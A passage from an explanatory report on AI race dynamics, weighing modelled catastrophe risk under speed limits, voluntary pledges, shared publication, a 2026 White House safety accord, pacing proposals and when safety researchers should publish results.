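| 1 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 66% | 63% | 31% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% | 9% | 3.5% |

(The 31% and 9% come from applying Gan's formulas to the 12-month rule. Gan published the other figures.)

Freezing research at 50% slows nobody down at first, but it preserves the whole gain from later safety progress. Under the 12-month rule, which holds research at 7.7%, a yield one quarter higher lowers risk by 16 percentage points, compared with 9 in the race. Safety knowledge in the model equals the yield multiplied by the months of research, so a higher yield adds more knowledge when companies have more months for research.

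The best common rule preserves less of the gain because the companies adjust it to suit themselves. When the yield rises by a quarter, they raise their research share from 0.06% to 0.22% and finish in about 58 months instead of 69. The risk would have fallen to about 3.2% by Gan's formulas if they had stayed at 0.06%, but it falls only to 4.9%. They lose roughly two thirds of the gain, a larger fraction than racing companies lose, although the loss is less than 2 percentage points.

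This response can't be due to competition, which the rule has removed. The companies are going so slowly that little danger remains, so another month would remove little, and a higher yield leaves even less to remove. A 10% higher yield lowers the value of another month by 33% at this pace, compared with 2% at a research share of 50%. Like Trammell's lone laboratory, the companies choose to use some of the improvement to get the rewards earlier.

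The pace that is best for the three companies may not be best for everyone. Their customers would wait nearly six years for the most capable systems, so a regulator who considered the customers' interests would allow a faster pace. Considering everyone a catastrophe would harm would favor a slower one. Gan does not estimate which of these considerations matters more.

### What one careful company achieves

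If only one company slows to 0.06%, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Each company creates a third of the danger, so the risk would be about 61% if the other two kept the same speed. It falls further because they also slow down, from 50% to 35%. With one competitor effectively out of contention, a head start is worth a little less to each of them.

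Milder restraint also does less when only one company adopts it. If one company alone cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas a rule holding all three companies to 10% would lower it to 52%.

If one company slows down, its rivals might even speed up. Each company in Gan's model keeps some value if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize. With three evenly matched companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times that value. If it is worth less, they speed up. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a very small slowdown by one company doesn't change the others' speed.

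Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to go slowly, because each would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint without enforcement, but only because each can watch the other and respond.

### Publishing every capability discovery

Gan finds that companies might slow to the same 0.06% without any limit on research if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable.

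A company that discovers a better way to train models would then gain no lead, because its rivals would have the method on the same day. The discovery would also bring forward more dangerous systems at all three companies. The company would therefore gain no prize by going faster, and it would weigh the whole danger its research creates for the industry when deciding how much research to do. Without shared discoveries, removing the reward for arriving early would leave the companies at 0.33%, because each would still ignore two thirds of the danger from its own system.

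The result depends on complete and immediate disclosure, and real publication would fall short of that. A company that waits three months to publish has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some of its research private has a reason to race on that part. Companies would be tempted to withhold their best discoveries, so somebody would have to check what they disclose. Publication also helps foreign companies, which the model leaves out.

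AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement. It considers it less desirable for the United States to publish alone, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the discoveries anyway.

### The White House Accord

The main commitment that American companies made in 2026 concerns safety controls and leaves speed alone. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of protection:

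- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that they help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks or break into computer systems themselves.
- **An internal checking team.** Its staff make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent organisation assesses the controls.
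- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the other three layers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of laws later.

The accord's supporters think companies can police themselves because they need the public's trust. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned", and the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei also signed but called the accord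 only "a start".

Developers also have a principled reason to keep speed out of a private pact. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should be made through democratic processes.

Gan argues that audits without a speed limit can only partly lower the risk, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. If audits led every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the risk would still be 53.6% with racing, compared with 4.1% under the best common rule. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its speed.

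This argument assumes companies already know how dangerous their systems are. If an auditor shows a company that a safeguard works less well than it thought, the company may slow down for its own sake, as the careful developers did when they learned their technique removed only a quarter of the danger. Audits might therefore affect speed in a way Gan's model can't represent. The effect would be larger if rivals learned of the findings too, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

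### Proposals to pace the frontier

Other people have proposed limiting speed directly. AI Futures Project suggested four ways for the US government to do so in August 2026, beginning with the simplest:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their most advanced models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers with existing ones.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies would have to reserve most of their computing power for customers and safety research.
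- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could automate their research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public might then get new models before the companies used them to build stronger ones.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's danger, and the government would forbid it to exceed a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

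The government would choose either the second or the third, and the fourth would need the most preparation. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

A safety breakthrough would let companies move faster under a limit on risk, but wouldn't by itself let them do so under a pause or a fixed research share. AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of limiting risk, because companies would have a reason to invent safer methods and could advance when doing so was safe. For a breakthrough to lower the risk as well, the government would have to tighten the limit as safety improved.

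A fixed share provides most of the extra time early, while AI is relatively weak, but slowing down would help most near the end of the takeoff period. Better algorithms also let a company achieve more with the same computing power. AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the capability of internal models and adjust the shares.

IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional approach. The government and companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and treat these as thresholds. A company that crossed one would have a reason to move people and computing power into safety research or into new uses of existing AI. IFP warns that slowing down could delay medical treatments and economic growth, but it thinks an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with something worse, such as a ban on data centres. Even with this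 pacing, progress could still be faster than it is today.

Some campaigners want a broader slowdown. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI.

### Foreign rivals, verification and incumbents

A national limit doesn't bind foreign companies. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly strict rules may drive development to places with less oversight. In that case, some of the danger would move abroad instead of disappearing.

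AI Futures Project replies that the United States has time to slow down. It estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. Slowing down might even lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

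A year's delay is far shorter than the 69-month takeoff period under Gan's best common rule. The 12-month rule better indicates what the United States could achieve alone. In Gan's model, it leaves a 47% risk, close to the 44% left by doubling the safety yield while the companies race. Doing both lowers the risk to about 9%.

Someone must also check that companies obey any limit. AI Futures Project would send auditors into the companies with the same access as privileged employees. The auditors could see how much computing power served customers, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because many projects mix the two. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the computing power reserved for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve capabilities would then be paying for work that all its rivals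 could use. Full publication might discourage researchers from testing safety techniques on the company's best methods, so auditors could approve some exceptions.

IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce domestic rules through the threat of legal action, without new technology. International checks are harder because a government could hide whole data centres. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding tools for monitoring AI chips.

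Applying the same limit to every company could also protect established ones. Suppose an established company has a million chips and a newcomer has 100,000, and both may use only 5% for capability research. The established company then has 50,000 chips for that research and the newcomer has 5,000. Without the limit, the newcomer could try to catch up by putting nearly all its chips into research.

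In Gan's model, fewer competitors mean less risk, so a rule that kept newcomers out might make people safer but leave customers with less choice. IFP considers concentrated power dangerous in itself and wants policies that neither create it nor disadvantage cautious companies. AI Futures Project adds that a government could misuse subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed share for everyone.

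Agreements between companies raise the competition-law problem at issue in the September lawsuit. Gan thinks the law should distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### When to publish a safety result

Until there is a limit on speed, safety researchers have to consider how companies will respond to their results. Stafford and colleagues used a model of two rivals to suggest sometimes delaying partial results, and the same model shows when waiting would help.

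In this example, two rivals are tied at level 2 with an enmity of 0.3. Full deployment carries a 25% risk of disaster and cautious deployment 5%. The table shows the total risk after each of three possible improvements, calculated from the earlier settings.

| Improvement | What the rivals do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deploy cautiously | 9% |
| Risk of full deployment cut to 19% | Deploy fully | 20% |
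| Risk of full deployment cut to 5% | Deploy fully | 5% |
| Risk of cautious deployment cut to 1% | Deploy cautiously | 2% |

A researcher who could only cut the risk of full deployment to 19% would do better to wait to publish. Once further work brought that risk below about 8%, publishing all the work together would make the rivals safer than they were at the start.

The researcher could also work on the less powerful version. Cutting its risk from 5% to 1% makes it safer and gives the rivals less reason to abandon it. They would switch to full deployment only if the risk of full deployment fell below about 15%, instead of about 21%. For an AI company, this might mean improving the safeguards on a limited agent that people supervise before working on safeguards that would let it act alone.

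But delay can easily do harm. If enmity were 0.6, the rivals would already be deploying fully at a 25% risk, so the cut to 19% would lower the total risk from 26% to 20%. A researcher deciding whether to delay would have to know how hostile the rivals were and how close they were to changing their behaviour, and nobody has measured either for AI companies.

Publishing at once also lets other researchers find mistakes and build on the work, so the large improvement may arrive sooner. A secret technique might leak to one company first. In the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' race, making safety cheaper for only the trailing developer raised the risk from 60% to 73%. A speed limit would further weaken the case for delay. If a regulator had already barred both rivals from full deployment, publishing the cut to 19% would leave the total risk at 9%, so the researcher could share it immediately.
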